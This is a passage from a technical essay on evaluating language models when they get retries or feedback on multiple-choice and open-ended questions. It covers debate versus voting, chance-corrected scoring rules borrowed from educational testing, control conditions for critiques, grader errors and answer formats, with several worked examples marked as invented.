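| Both right | 64.3% | 98.4% |
| One right, one wrong | 42.3% | 55.5% |
| Both wrong | 13.6% | 1.1% |

Qwen almost never found the right answer when neither of the two answers was right. When one was, it did little better than picking between them at random. It seems to have narrowed its options to those two answers, which the prompt encouraged by asking which person's answer was correct. This helped little because the model could not tell which one was right. Human critics, who were allowed to reject both, may have behaved differently.

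In another experiment, people judged answers from models that outperformed them at the task. On an English exam, participants scored 34.4% alone, and Qwen2.5-7B scored 52.3%. After reading two of the model's answers, participants scored 59.4%, higher than either had scored alone. But Wen and colleagues had removed every question that the model always got wrong, which raised the chance that one of the two answers was correct. A supervisor would not have this advantage in practice.

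### Debate among models compared with voting

Multi-agent debate is a different method with a similar name. Several models, often copies of the same one, answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. There is no judge, and a majority vote usually decides the final answer.

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, tested how much debate adds to voting. They used five copies of a model on seven benchmarks and compared a vote taken after debate with a vote on the first answers. Five of the benchmarks have closed-answer tasks, while the other two, arithmetic and GSM8K, have no answer options. The averages below are calculated from their results for two rounds of debate in which every model reads all the others' responses.

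| Model and benchmarks | One answer | Vote after debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, five closed-answer benchmarks | 67.2% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two maths benchmarks | 84.3% | 82.3% | 96.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, five closed-answer benchmarks | 57.4% | 64.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two maths benchmarks | 73.6% | 80.7% | 88.2% |

On closed-answer tasks, debate did slightly better than voting with one model and slightly worse with the other. On maths, voting without debate was clearly better, and it needed 5 responses where debate used 15. The lack of a consistent advantage for debate on the closed-answer tasks suggests that reading other answers did not help the models mainly by narrowing the options.

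Choi and colleagues explain the result with a mathematical model of debate. Each participant starts with a certain weight of belief in every answer and adds one unit for each vote it sees. Suppose the total weight is S, a share p of it is on the right answer, and N votes come in. If the other participants are also right with probability p, the expected number of correct votes is Np, and the new expected share is

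(pS + pN)/(S + N) = p.

Belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected value never changes. Individual debates may drift towards the truth or away from it, but these movements cancel out on average.

The proof assumes that participants count answers and ignore the quality of arguments. If correct arguments were more persuasive than incorrect ones, the expected belief in the correct answer would rise. The claim that debate adds nothing therefore follows partly from this assumption, so the evidence for it has to come from the experiments, where the average accuracy of individual participants stayed roughly flat from round to round.

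Choi and colleagues also tried a version that uses the answer key. Once a participant gave the right answer, the program kept it for all later rounds, like a retry loop that stops on success. With five rounds of debate, Qwen's average rose from 70.8% to 82.9%, compared with 76.9% from voting alone. The researchers present this as an upper bound that nobody could reach in practice.

Even with this help, the participants seldom ruled out answers. One benchmark asks which of two responses a person would prefer, so a participant that switched answers after an error would always be right. Qwen reached only 59.7% on it after five rounds. The program did not tell the participants when they were wrong, and they apparently kept repeating their answers or agreeing with one another.

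Two variants that didn't need the answer key encouraged participants to keep or adopt the majority answer. They did better than ordinary debate on average, but their best average, 76.3%, was slightly below the plain vote.

Huang and colleagues had already made a similar comparison in 2023. On GSM8K, three copies of GPT-3.5 that debated for two rounds produced nine responses per question and reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote among nine independent responses reached 88.2%. Independence probably made the difference, because a majority vote works best when the wrong answers differ, and models that read each other's answers can end up making the same mistake.

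## Scoring rules and comparison conditions

Evaluators can avoid mistaking the elimination of wrong answers for better reasoning by scoring each attempt against what guessing would achieve at that point. They can also compare the retry with conditions that give the model the same shorter list of options, the same verdict or the same amount of text.

### Correcting for chance at each attempt

Chance correction rescales a score so that guessing gives 0 and perfect performance gives 1:

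(score − chance)/(1 − chance).

On a four-option question, a random guess has a 25% chance of being correct on the first attempt. If the guesser avoids rejected answers, the chance rises to 33% on the second attempt, 50% on the third and 100% on the fourth, so the fourth attempt gives an evaluator no information. In the following invented example, a model gets up to three attempts at each of 1,000 four-option questions and never repeats a rejected answer.

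| Attempt | Questions tried | Right | Accuracy | Chance | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 25% | 47% |
| Second | 400 | 160 | 40% | 33.3% | 10% |
| Third | 240 | 132 | 55% | 50% | 10% |

The model ends with 892 of 1,000 questions right, but guessing at random among the remaining options after the first attempt would have brought the total to 86.7%. On the second and third attempts, where chance was 33% and 50%, the model's accuracy was only a tenth of the way from chance to 100%. An evaluator who kept chance at 25% throughout would correct the running totals of 60%, 76% and 89.2% to 47%, 68% and 86%, which would make the improvement look large.

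Corrected scores can also be negative. If the model had fixed only 80 of its 400 errors on the second attempt, its corrected score would be −20%. Like a comparison with the random-elimination baseline, a corrected score doesn't show how the model reached its answers.

### Partial knowledge in educational testing

Exam designers faced the problem of guessing long before anyone tested a language model. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, found 21 scoring rules in 258 sources. On a five-option test, someone who knows half the answers and guesses the rest would average anywhere from −60% to 92%, depending on the rule. (The 92% comes from a rule that awards 0.8 of a point for a wrong answer.) They trace the classical correction for guessing to a 1924 paper by Holzinger. With R right answers, W wrong answers and M options per question, the score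 is

R − W/(M − 1).

*Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (Frary, 1988) explains that formula scoring assumes people either know an answer or guess blindly among all the options. With four options, blind guessing produces on average one right answer for every three wrong ones, so the scorer deducts one point for every three wrong answers. If nobody skips a question, dividing the score by the number of questions gives the same figure as the chance correction above.

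The formula undercorrects when people can rule out some options. In one of Frary's examples, a test taker eliminates one wrong option on each of 15 four-option questions and guesses among the other three. On average, the test taker gets 5 right and 10 wrong, for a corrected score of 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points. Frary therefore calls the word "correction" a misnomer.

A retry can raise a model's score above the assumed chance level without any knowledge on the model's part. On a four-option question, a model that rules out its wrong first answer and guesses blindly among the other three will be right a third of the time. If the evaluator still sets chance at 25% for the second attempt, the model's expected score after correction for guessing is 11%.

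When everyone answers every question, the formula also leaves the ranking of test takers unchanged, because it only stretches the scale. So it won't change which of two models leads on a single attempt. Correcting for chance matters when comparing scores with different chance levels, such as those from first and second attempts or from different benchmarks.

#### Answering until correct

In an answer-until-correct test, people keep choosing until they find the right option. Rand Wilcox's *Solving measurement problems with an answer-until-correct scoring procedure* describes how the extra attempts can be used to check whether people guess at random and to correct their scores for partial information. Wilcox's *Bounds on the k out of n Reliability of a Test* sets out the assumptions that people eliminate as many wrong options as they can and then choose at random among the rest.

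One can estimate the share of people who know an answer by subtracting the share who get it right on the second attempt from the share who get it right on the first. People who have narrowed the question to two or more options are equally likely to find the answer on either attempt, so the subtraction cancels them out and leaves only those who knew it.

The same calculation works across the questions one model answers. In the invented example, the model got 60% of all questions right on the first attempt and 16% on the second, so it knew 44% of the answers. After three attempts, it had 10.8% wrong. Under Wilcox's assumptions, a question can need a fourth attempt only if the model could eliminate no options, and a quarter of such questions do. The model therefore had no useful knowledge on 43.2% of the questions and partial knowledge on the remaining 12.8%.

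Wilcox's model implies that the share of right answers never rises from one attempt to the next, which can be checked against data. Of 30 items Wilcox had analysed, two fitted the model poorly. For such items he suggests a different model, in which some people are misinformed and try several wrong options before they consider the right one. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (Frary, 1980) shows that misinformation always leads to a lower expected score than complete ignorance.

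Calibrated ranked elimination also produces shares that fall from one attempt to the next, so a good fit does not prove that people choose at random after eliminating what they can. The calculation assumes that nobody repeats a rejected option. This is reasonable for students with scratch cards, which show what they have already tried, but not for many language models.

*Integrated Testlets and the Immediate Feedback Assessment Technique* (2013) describes physics exams that used such cards and gave partial credit for a right answer on the second attempt. It reports that this credit helped distinguish stronger students from weaker ones. A right second answer can come from a good initial ranking of the options or from fresh thought. Both reflect knowledge, so the difference matters little for grading students, but it does matter for a claim that feedback made a model reason better.

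#### Crossing out wrong options

Elimination scoring goes back to a 1956 paper by Coombs, Milholland and Womer. Test takers cross out the options they believe are wrong. Under the traditional rule for a question with M options, each wrong option they cross out earns 1/(M − 1) of a point, and crossing out the right answer loses a full point. Test takers who cross out options at random therefore score zero on average, however many they cross out.

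This rule gives the same credit for every elimination. Someone who removes two wrong options from a list of five earns half a point. Under the classical correction, the same person would guess among the remaining three and average a sixth of a point. This difference helps explain why average marks rise under traditional elimination scoring. Vanderoost, Janssen and colleagues (2018), in *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments*, tested an adapted rule on 683 medical students in Belgium. Compared with the classical penalty, marks did not rise, students left fewer questions blank, and there were strong indications that they guessed less.

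Test-takers benefit from guessing if crossing out the right answer loses them only the points for that question. *More "Oust The Incorrect"* shows that a guesser's expected score under this rule depends on how many options they remove. *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (1997) found that the best scoring method depended on the test's content.

### The same rules applied to language models

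In August 2026, *Check The Scoreboard* compared these rules on 31 language models, using 1,000 questions each from ARC (school science), MMLU and SuperGPQA (a graduate-level test with many options per question). The table's third column shows how closely each rule's ranking of the models on ARC matched their ranking by ordinary accuracy, where 1 is perfect agreement. The last column is calculated from the rules.

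| Rule | How it scores an answer | Agreement with accuracy | Average for blind guessing, four options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative marking | 1 if right, −1/(M − 1) if wrong, 0 for abstaining | 0.94 | 0 |
| Elimination | Share of wrong options removed, or 0 if the right one goes | 0.80 | Up to 0.33 |
| Elimination with penalty | 1/(M − 1) per wrong option removed, −1 for the right one | 0.80 | 0 |
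| Confidence-based marking | 1 or 0 at low confidence, 2 or −2 at medium, 3 or −6 at high | 0.95 | 0.25 of 3 points, at low confidence |
| Point allocation | Accuracy of the probabilities that the model gives to the options | 0.86 | Depends on the scale |
| Answer until correct | 1 for a right first answer, less for each further attempt | 0.86 | 0.50 |

Rewording the ordinary instructions gave a ranking agreement of 0.93, so negative marking and confidence-based marking changed the ranking no more than rewording did. The other four rules changed it more, which the researchers take as a sign that those rules measure different abilities.

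Some of the changes look more like formatting failures. Llama 3.1 70B answered 88.5% of the ARC questions correctly but scored exactly 0 when it had to allocate points. GLM-4.6 fell from 14th place to 30th under the same rule, and its fall accounts for about 0.05 of the agreement lost under that rule. For the elimination rule with a penalty, the prompt also described a harsher penalty than the scorer applied. With four options, a model that followed the prompt should have eliminated an option only if that option had less than a 20% chance of being right, but the threshold under the penalty actually applied was 25%.

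The answer-until-correct rule is the most relevant to retries, and it doesn't correct for chance. A program that tried the options in random order would average 0.5, however many there were. On SuperGPQA, 9 of the 28 models with a score fell below this, even though the prompt included an instruction not to choose a rejected answer again. Command R7B scored lowest, at 0.166. A low limit on attempts would also reduce the program's average, so some of the nine may still have done better than guessing.

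GPT-4.1 ranked 17th on SuperGPQA by ordinary accuracy, with 39.4%, but 4th under answer-until-correct scoring, with 0.805. It would have scored less than 0.70 if it had guessed after every first error. If its first answers were about as accurate as in the single-attempt run, its later choices must have been much better than guesses. A good initial ranking of the options could explain this just as well as self-correction.

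The paper also compares its rankings with those of LLM Arena, a site where users vote for the answers they prefer. Rankings from answer-until-correct scoring often agreed best with the site's. For a subset of the models on ARC, the agreement was 0.86, compared with 0.79 for ordinary accuracy. Agreement was even higher, at 0.89, when models were asked to review their answer once. The paper concludes that users value models that can reflect and correct themselves. But a high answer-until-correct score also requires obeying an explicit instruction not to repeat answers, so the agreement may only show that users like models that follow instructions.

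On SuperGPQA, the repeated attempts raised the median number of input tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) from about 1,600 under ordinary scoring to about 45,700.

### Right answers that survive a change of options

Another way to discount luck is to require a model to get the same question right several times. Cavalin and colleagues, who gave models 26 variants of each medical question, turned this into a score called Consistency-Rebalanced Accuracy:

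accuracy × [1 − (accuracy − share of questions right in every variant)].

| Model | Accuracy | Right in every variant | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85% | 73% | 74% |
| MedLlama3 | 74% | 18% | 32% |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 73% | 31% | 42% |
| BioMistral | 38% | 11% | 28% |

MedLlama3 had slightly higher ordinary accuracy than BioMedical Llama3 but was much less consistent. Guessing can't explain a perfect record, because even with ten variants of five options each, a random guesser would get them all right only about once in ten million tries.

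Averages over the variants are less trustworthy, because only ten of the 26 keep all five options. Eight have two options and eight have three, so random guessing would average 33% over all the variants, compared with 20% over those with five options. BioMistral averaged 58% over all the variants but 43% over those with five options. As in a retry, chance has to be recalculated because there are fewer options to choose from.

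Requiring a perfect record is strict. A model with an independent 98% chance of getting each of the 26 variants right would still miss at least one on 41% of the questions. The adjusted score can also be the same for models with very different accuracy. If neither has any consistent answers, a random guesser with 20% accuracy and a model with 80% accuracy both score 16%. The share of questions answered correctly in every variant is easier to interpret on its own.

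An evaluator could repeat the second attempt several times, with the remaining options in a different order each time, and count a correction only if the model is right every time. A model guessing at random among three options would have a 1 in 27 chance of being right three times in a row. This would filter out most lucky guesses but not ranked elimination, since a model with a clear second choice would pick it every time.

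### The best of several random runs

Luck also inflates results when researchers try several prompts and report the best one. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, argue that the best of t prompts should be compared with the best of t random guessers. If F(k) is the probability that one guesser gets at most k of n questions right, the expected accuracy of the best guesser is

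(1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)^t − F(k − 1)^t],

where the sum runs over k from 0 to n. The expression in brackets is the probability that the best of the t guessers gets exactly k right. With 100 two-option questions and ten guessers, the expected maximum is 57.5%. With 1,000 questions, it would take more than 10,000 guessers to reach that level.

Yauney and Mimno tested six models with about 7 billion parameters on 16 tasks, trying up to 200 sets of worked examples in the prompt. In 255 of 288 experiments, the best result beat the usual guessing baseline. In 56 of those (22%), it did not beat the best of an equal number of random guessers.

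The random-guessing baseline is much lower when the researcher has to choose one run for the whole test than it is for pass@k. With ten random runs on a true/false test, pass@10 is 99.9%, because almost every question gets a right answer in at least one run. The best single run gets only about 57.5% of the questions right.

Trying several feedback prompts and reporting only the best result also inflates scores. With 100 initially wrong four-option questions, guessing among the untried options would correct 33% on average, but the best of ten such runs would correct about 41%. The 41% baseline may be somewhat too high, because real prompts probably produce more similar answers than independent guessers do. Choosing the prompt on one set of questions and testing it on another avoids the problem.

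### Six conditions for one experiment

Scoring rules can show that a model did better than guessing, but not why. To find out, evaluators need to change one condition at a time. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 four-option questions correctly on its first attempt. The evaluator runs six different second attempts on each of the 400 missed questions, starting each from the same point so that nothing carries over. The results below are invented.

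| Condition | What the model receives | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Independent resample | The original question, with no record of the first attempt | 60 (15%) |
| Neutral review | Its first answer and a request to review it | 48 (12%) |
| "Wrong" only | Its first answer and the verdict | 112 (28%) |
| Silent removal | The question without the option it tried, and no record of the first attempt | 180 (45%) |
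| True critique | Its first answer, the verdict and a critique of that answer | 216 (54%) |
| Critique from another question | Its first answer, the verdict and an unrelated critique of similar length | 124 (31%) |

The independent resample measures how many errors disappear by luck. *Critique-GRPO* (2025) describes testing critiques only on questions that a model has persistently failed, which reduces the effect of luck but doesn't measure it.

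Silent removal of the first answer corrects 120 more errors than the independent resample, a difference of 30 percentage points. The model sees no verdict and no earlier answer in either condition, so the difference comes from the missing option. That difference includes both the effect of blind exclusion and the effect of any knowledge in the model's first ranking. Pan and Wang also barred the first answer, but they told the model that it had been wrong.

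A model corrects 64 more errors when told its answer is wrong than when given a neutral request to review it, a difference of 16 points. This gain combines the effect of ruling out the rejected answer with the model's tendency to change its answer when told it is wrong. Separating the two requires testing the same feedback on right answers.

The true critique corrects 92 more errors (23 points) than the critique from another question. Both conditions include the verdict and a similar amount of text, so the difference must come from the critique's content about this question. That content may include hints about the answer, which the evaluator would have to check for separately.

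An unrelated critique is a better control than no critique. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% on MATH-500 when it criticised its answer before revising it and 55.6% when it skipped that step. The paper concludes that the critique provided useful feedback and not just more text. But skipping the critique also removes its text, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the feedback from the effect of the extra text. An unrelated critique could confuse the model and make the true one look better. The invented results show no sign of this, because the unrelated critique did slightly better than feedback of only "wrong".

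Evaluators could divide the useful content further. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) separates the part of a critique that quotes the faulty step from the part that explains why it is wrong. Giving the model only the quotation would show whether it can work out why the step is wrong.

#### How certain is the difference?

Because both critique conditions use the same 400 questions, the uncertainty depends on the questions where they disagree. Suppose the model is right with both critiques on 96 questions, only with the true critique on 120, and only with the unrelated one on 28. With b = 120, c = 28 and n = 400, the standard error of the difference is

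√(b + c − (b − c)²/n)/n = 2.8 points.

The 95% interval for the 23-point difference therefore runs from about 17.5 to 28.5 points.

Even this doesn't rule out exclusion, since a critique may lead the model to drop an answer it would otherwise have repeated. A stricter comparison sets the true critique against silent removal, which forces the model to abandon its first answer. Here the critique leads by only 36 questions, or 9 points. If the model solves 76 questions only with the critique and 40 only with removal, the confidence interval for that lead runs from about 4 to 14 points.

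On the full test, the critique raises accuracy from 60% to 81.6%. Silently removing the rejected option would have raised it to 78%, so only 3.6 points of the 21.6-point gain go beyond the effect of removal. The two conditions also differ in whether the model sees its first attempt, and seeing it may make the model more likely to repeat a mistake. Removing the rejected option in both critique conditions would give a cleaner estimate of what the critique adds.

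The precision depends on the number of errors, not the number of questions. A model that got 95% right at first would make only 50 errors, and the last interval would widen from about ±5 points to about ±15. Evaluators who test strong models need harder questions or many more of them.

#### Testing the right answers too

The evaluator sends the model the same messages after the 600 answers that were initially right, even though "wrong" is false for these answers. The model's reactions to this false verdict show how much of its response to a verdict is compliance.

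| Condition | Right answers abandoned (invented) |
|---|---|
| Neutral review | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| "Wrong" only | 150 of 600 (25%) |
| Critique from another question | 168 of 600 (28%) |

When the model is falsely told that a right answer is wrong, it abandons that answer 20 percentage points more often than after a neutral review. Ruling out a right answer can't help the model, so this difference measures compliance with the verdict. If the evaluator had sent "wrong" after every answer, the model would have lost 150 right answers and gained 112, and its accuracy would have fallen to 56.2%. When the evaluator uses the answer key to send "wrong" only after wrong answers, the same behaviour raises accuracy to 71.2%.

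Silent removal has no direct equivalent on these questions because it would delete the right answer. The closest equivalent to the true critique is a critique from a critic whom the evaluator instructs to find fault with the right answer.

### Why a paired significance test is not enough

Renze and Guven's significance test could not show better reasoning, because their agents retried only wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall. McNemar's test, the usual choice for such comparisons, would have the same problem here if it compared the second attempts with the first. A program that guessed among the untried options would correct about 133 of the 400 errors, with a p-value of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Sampling a new answer, which corrected 60, would also easily reach significance. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only makes the p-value smaller.

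The test is informative when it compares two kinds of second attempt on the same errors, since either kind can succeed where the other fails. For example, attempts given the true critique succeeded on 120 questions where attempts given a critique from another question failed, and the reverse happened on 28.

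## Open-ended questions and other answer formats

The most direct way to make elimination less useful is to stop listing the options. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a model that rules out its first answer and guesses again at random has only a 1 in 999 chance of being right.

But some questions have few possible answers even without a list of options. The question about the planet with the shortest day has only eight. A model that knows giant planets spin fast can narrow these to four, and after wrongly answering Saturn it has three left, as many as with the original list. "Who flew the first powered aeroplane at Kitty Hawk?" has only two candidates for a model that remembers the Wright brothers but not which of them was at the controls. If its first answer is wrong, the other brother must be the right one.

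Many tests that look open-ended have answers like these. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on Australian clinical rules, using questions whose answers fill 228 fields. Of these, 85 are yes/no, 103 are numbers, 14 have a printed list of options and only 26 are free text. The benchmark's correction for guessing treats numbers as impossible to guess. But on a question about how many years of preventive treatment a teenager needs after acute rheumatic fever, 19 models answered 5, which is the current rule, and 8 answered 10, which is the older rule. If a model that answered 10 were told it was wrong, 5 would be an obvious next guess.

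### Estimating the number of answers from samples

An evaluator can estimate how many different answers a model might give to a question by asking it repeatedly. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) describe several ways to do this in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*. They developed these methods to detect unreliable answers, but the methods also suit evaluations that allow retries. The first step is to group answers that mean the same thing, so that "Jupiter" and "the planet Jupiter" count as one.

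Suppose a model answers the planet question 20 times and gives Saturn 11 times, Jupiter 5 times, Neptune twice, and Uranus and Earth once each. The simple count is five answers. To allow for answers that haven't appeared yet, the Good–Turing estimate uses the number of answers seen exactly once, f₁. With k different answers in n samples, it is

k × n/(n − f₁) = 5 × 20/(20 − 2) = 5.6.

Small samples tend to miss rare answers. McCabe and colleagues calculate that if an answer's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, ten samples will miss at least one answer on average once there are more than four. The estimate has no value when every sample is different, but in that case the model probably has so many candidate answers that exclusion hardly matters.

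For retries, common answers matter more than rare ones. If p_j is the share of samples that give answer j, the effective number of answers is

exp(−Σ p_j ln p_j).

The effective number of answers is the number of equally likely answers that would leave the same uncertainty, which is 3.3 in the example. After the evaluator rejects Saturn, the remaining nine samples are split 5, 2, 1 and 1, and the effective number is 3.2. A random guess among that many equally likely answers would succeed about 32% of the time, nearly the same as on a four-option question after one option is ruled out. Answering Jupiter, the most common remaining answer, would succeed 56% of the time if the samples reflect calibrated beliefs.

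Both figures assume that the right answer is among the samples. When a question involves a common misconception, every sample may be wrong, and switching from one to another then doesn't help. Evaluators can avoid this assumption by measuring, across a whole test, how often the second most common answer is right when the most common one is wrong. This rate gives a ranked-elimination baseline for open-ended questions.

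### What each format controls

The table shows how often a second attempt would succeed if a model avoided its rejected answer and guessed among the rest.

| Format | Success of a blind second guess | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Four listed options | 33% | – |
| Free response | Near 0%, but up to 100% if only two answers are plausible | Grading errors and lost questions |
| One hundred listed options | 1% | Long prompts and many wrong options to write |
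| Four options, with new wrong ones after an error | 25% if the model can't see the first list, otherwise 33% or more | The model loses its record of the first attempt |
| Four options including "none of the above" | 33% | Models may be biased against "none" |
| Twenty options shared by five questions | About 5%, but 33% if the model can tell which options belong to the question | Questions must come in groups |

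### Free response with a reference answer

Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, make a broader case for asking models to write their answers. They argue that multiple-choice questions test whether a model can recognise an answer rather than produce one, and mainly test basic knowledge, and that people seldom ask models to pick the best option. They estimate that about 7% of queries in a collection of ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare something, whereas 71% of the tasks in GPT-4's published evaluation were multiple choice.

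Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber propose two replacements for standard multiple-choice questions. In constructed response, the model writes a short answer without seeing any options. In explanation multiple choice, it picks an option and justifies it. The second format would be useful for retries, because a model that merely moved to the next option would have to give a reason for the switch. This would work only if graders could tell a sound reason from a merely plausible one, and the researchers acknowledge that this still needs better metrics.

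Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested a form of constructed response called answer matching. A model answers without options, and a second model checks whether the answer means the same as a reference answer. On the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark, they measured how well several scoring methods agreed with a program that checks mathematical answers by rule, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Multiple choice scored 0.26, mostly because it gave credit for questions that the model could not answer in free form. Answer matching scored 0.97, even with a matcher of just 1.7 billion parameters.

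On MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, recent matchers agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Matching cost no more than multiple choice, because models wrote longer responses when given options. They typically worked out an answer first and, if it wasn't among the options, tried again or went through the options one by one.

The conversion lost more than half of the questions. Many needed the options to show what kind of answer was expected, and others had several right answers. A larger share of the remaining questions were about science and mathematics. Chandak and colleagues also didn't test whether the matcher would wrongly accept a response that gave several answers at once. In an experiment with retries, an answer such as "Saturn or Jupiter" would amount to two attempts, so graders need to reject it.

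### Grading errors can look like corrections

Free-response graders often reject right answers. In Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026), *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, a grader that required an exact match with a list of reference answers rejected 48 of 115 right answers (42%), though it accepted none of 26 wrong ones. In a larger sample, a language model that used the references to give a yes-or-no verdict rejected about 20% of right answers and accepted about 3% of wrong ones. The references were also incomplete, and about 30% of the answers the dataset labelled incorrect were factually right.

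Other studies differ on whether model graders more often reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. On legal questions, *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports that a model grader wrongly rejected 10.8% of all answers and wrongly accepted 0.9%. In *SLMJury* (2026), however, wrongly accepted answers made up 60–65% of the errors by the three best small graders.

Both kinds of error can inflate the gain from retries. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right, but the grader wrongly rejects 120 (20%) of those answers. The evaluator then sends these back along with about 400 wrong answers. If the model rewords the right answers and the grader accepts half of them this time, the evaluator records 60 corrections, or about 12% of the apparent errors, even though all 60 answers were already right.

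When an evaluation stops at the first accepted answer, each additional wrong answer gives the grader another chance to accept one by mistake. If a grader has an independent 3% chance of accepting each wrong answer, a model that gives ten different wrong answers has a 26% chance of getting one accepted. Evaluators could reduce both problems by having people grade a sample of first and later answers without knowing which is which.

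Multiple-choice scoring has errors too. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025), Molfese, Moroni and colleagues compared automatic scoring methods with human readers on responses from eight small models. A program that searched for phrases such as "the answer is C" agreed with the readers 98% of the time when the prompt required a fixed answer format. Agreement fell to 84% when the models reasoned step by step without a required format. An evaluator may therefore mistake a change in how clearly a model states its choice for a change in accuracy.

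### Answering from the options alone

A list of options can help even a model that hasn't seen the question. Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to pick the right answer from the options alone. It reached 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%. Random guessing would score 41% if each question had about 2.4 options instead of ten. GPT-4 Turbo generated MMLU-Pro's extra wrong options, which were apparently easy to tell from the right one.

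This measures how much information the options contain, which may be more than models normally use. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% from MMLU-Pro's options alone. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested whether cues in the options affect model rankings. They built a set of 820 commonsense questions, arranged in pairs that shared the same two options but had different right answers, so a model that ignored the question could score no better than chance. The 12 models tested ranked almost the same on this set as on the original questions. This suggests that no model relied on the cues much more than the others, but the cues could still have raised every model's score.

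Balepur and colleagues' October 2025 study of reasoning models responded to the view that answering correctly without seeing the question is always a flaw. They tested 12 models on three benchmarks, with and without step-by-step reasoning. When the models saw only the answer options, reasoning raised accuracy in only 15 of the 36 model-benchmark combinations. GPT-5 still scored 55.7% on ARC, a benchmark of school science questions, from the options alone.

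In their written reasoning, models sometimes used shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often they recalled facts about the options, noticed what the options had in common, or guessed the missing question. When a model guessed the question and then chose the right ARC option, its guess matched the original question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it chose wrongly.

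Inferring a question from its possible answers requires knowledge of the subject, so "shortcut" is a poor name for it. The evidence is limited because a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer, and the models may have seen these public questions in training. But the study shows that models can use a list of options for more than elimination, and removing the list also prevents those other uses.

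### Longer lists and fresh distractors

With one hundred options, ruling out one wrong answer raises the chance of guessing correctly only from 1/100 to 1/99. Lee and Son (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options*, asked models to find the one misspelled or wrongly spaced sentence in a list of Korean sentences. They used the same 30 faulty sentences throughout but drew new correct sentences for each of 1,000 trials per list length. With the harder set of distractors, accuracy fell as follows:

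| Model | 4 options | 100 options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| HyperCLOVAX-Think | 92.6% | 21.2% |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 81.2% | 14.0% |

Controls with longer prompts suggested that the main difficulty was comparing so many similar sentences, not the amount of text. HyperCLOVAX-Think chose from the first ten positions about 63% of the time, though they held only about 10% of the right answers. A very long list can therefore replace one kind of guessing with guessing by position.

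More options don't always make a question harder. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025), increasing the number of options from 5 to 11 made no significant difference to how GPT-4o or the Llama models performed on school maths problems. Elimination helps little if a model calculates the answer and then looks for it on the list.

Drawing new distractors after each failed attempt would keep the list at four options, but the right answer has to stay. In the planet example, the first list was Earth, Jupiter, Mars and Saturn, and the second might be Jupiter, Mercury, Uranus and Venus. A model that remembered the first list would see that only Jupiter was on both. Replacing only the rejected option doesn't solve this. If Neptune replaced Saturn, the model could infer that Neptune was wrong because it wasn't on the first list, which would leave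 three options.

To keep the chance of a correct guess at 25%, the evaluator has to start a new conversation without the first list. Lee and Son's separate trials work this way, although they weren't testing retries. The evaluator could still give the model a critique of its reasoning, as long as the critique didn't name any options.

New distractors must also be as plausible as the old ones. If a model chose Saturn because it couldn't decide between the two largest planets, replacing Saturn with Mercury makes the question easier. Epstein took some distractors from models' wrong answers in earlier runs, which is a practical way to keep them plausible.

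### "None of the above"

Ordinary multiple choice guarantees that the right answer is on the list, so ruling out three of four options proves the fourth. A "none of the above" option removes this guarantee if it is right on some questions and wrong on others. It doesn't stop a model from ruling out answers it has already tried when it gets a retry, because "none" is just another option to try.

When Sánchez Salido and colleagues replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", models lost an average of 57% of their accuracy on MMLU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 86% to 40%, while DeepSeek-R1-70B fell only from 72% to 60%. Since "none" was the right answer to every altered question, a model that always chose it would have scored 100%. A fairer test would mix altered and unaltered questions, so that a model couldn't score well by always choosing "none" or always avoiding it.

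### Pooled answers

Eltahir and colleagues tested 18 models on eight benchmarks of text, images and video using answer pooling, which merges the options of several questions into one list. Every model's accuracy fell on every benchmark. The table shows ordinary multiple-choice accuracy and then pooled accuracy for three of the models.

| Benchmark | Questions and options per group | Gemini 3.8 Flash | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen2.5-7B |
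|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY (long passages) | 5 and 20 | 95.5% → 92.3% | 76.6% → 56.2% | 70.4% → 46.7% |
| RACE (school reading exams) | 4 and 16 | 96.3% → 92.9% | 88.2% → 75.5% | 89.5% → 63.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 3 and 30 | 89.8% → 88.6% | 76.5% → 68.7% | 42.6% → 25.0% |
| GPQA | 5 and 20 | 88.7% → 81.2% | 65.5% → 50.8% | 31.6% → 23.4% |
| C-Eval (Chinese exams) | 5 and 20 | 94.4% → 91.6% | 73.2% → 61.3% | 76.2% → 49.4% |

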